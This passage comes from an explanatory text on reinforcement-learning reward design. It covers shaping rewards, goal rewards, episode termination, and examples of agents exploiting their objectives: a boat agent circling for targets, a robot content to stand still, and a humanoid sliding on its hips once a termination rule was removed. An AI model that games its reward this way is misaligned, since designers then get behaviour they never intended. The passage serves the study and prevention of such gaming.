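| The agent has not found the better behaviour | End stalled episodes, or start some near the goal | The cut-off may remove slow attempts that would have succeeded |

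The boat example shows why the first repair may not be enough. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. Converting it to a difference in potential would remove the advantage of circling, but it would also give every route the same total reward. Since the game does not directly reward progress, the designer would also have to add a reward for finishing.

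That reward should not be much larger than necessary. With γ = 0.999, the corridor robot can earn 1,000 by standing still, so the reward for reaching the door has to be higher than that. If the designer sets that reward at 2,000, the robot should attempt the walk whenever its chance of success is above about one-half, assuming a fall leaves it with almost nothing. If the reward is 10,000, a chance of one in ten is enough.

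If an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, the agent has no reason to slow down. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore counts an agent as successful only if it stays within a small distance of the goal for several consecutive steps.

Removing an early ending that an agent exploits can also remove a useful constraint on its behavior. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed the usual rule that ends an episode when a simulated humanoid's torso drops too low, to see what new ways of moving the humanoid would find. It fell over at once and learned to slide forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The rule had kept the robot upright, so a designer who removes it has to put that requirement into the reward.
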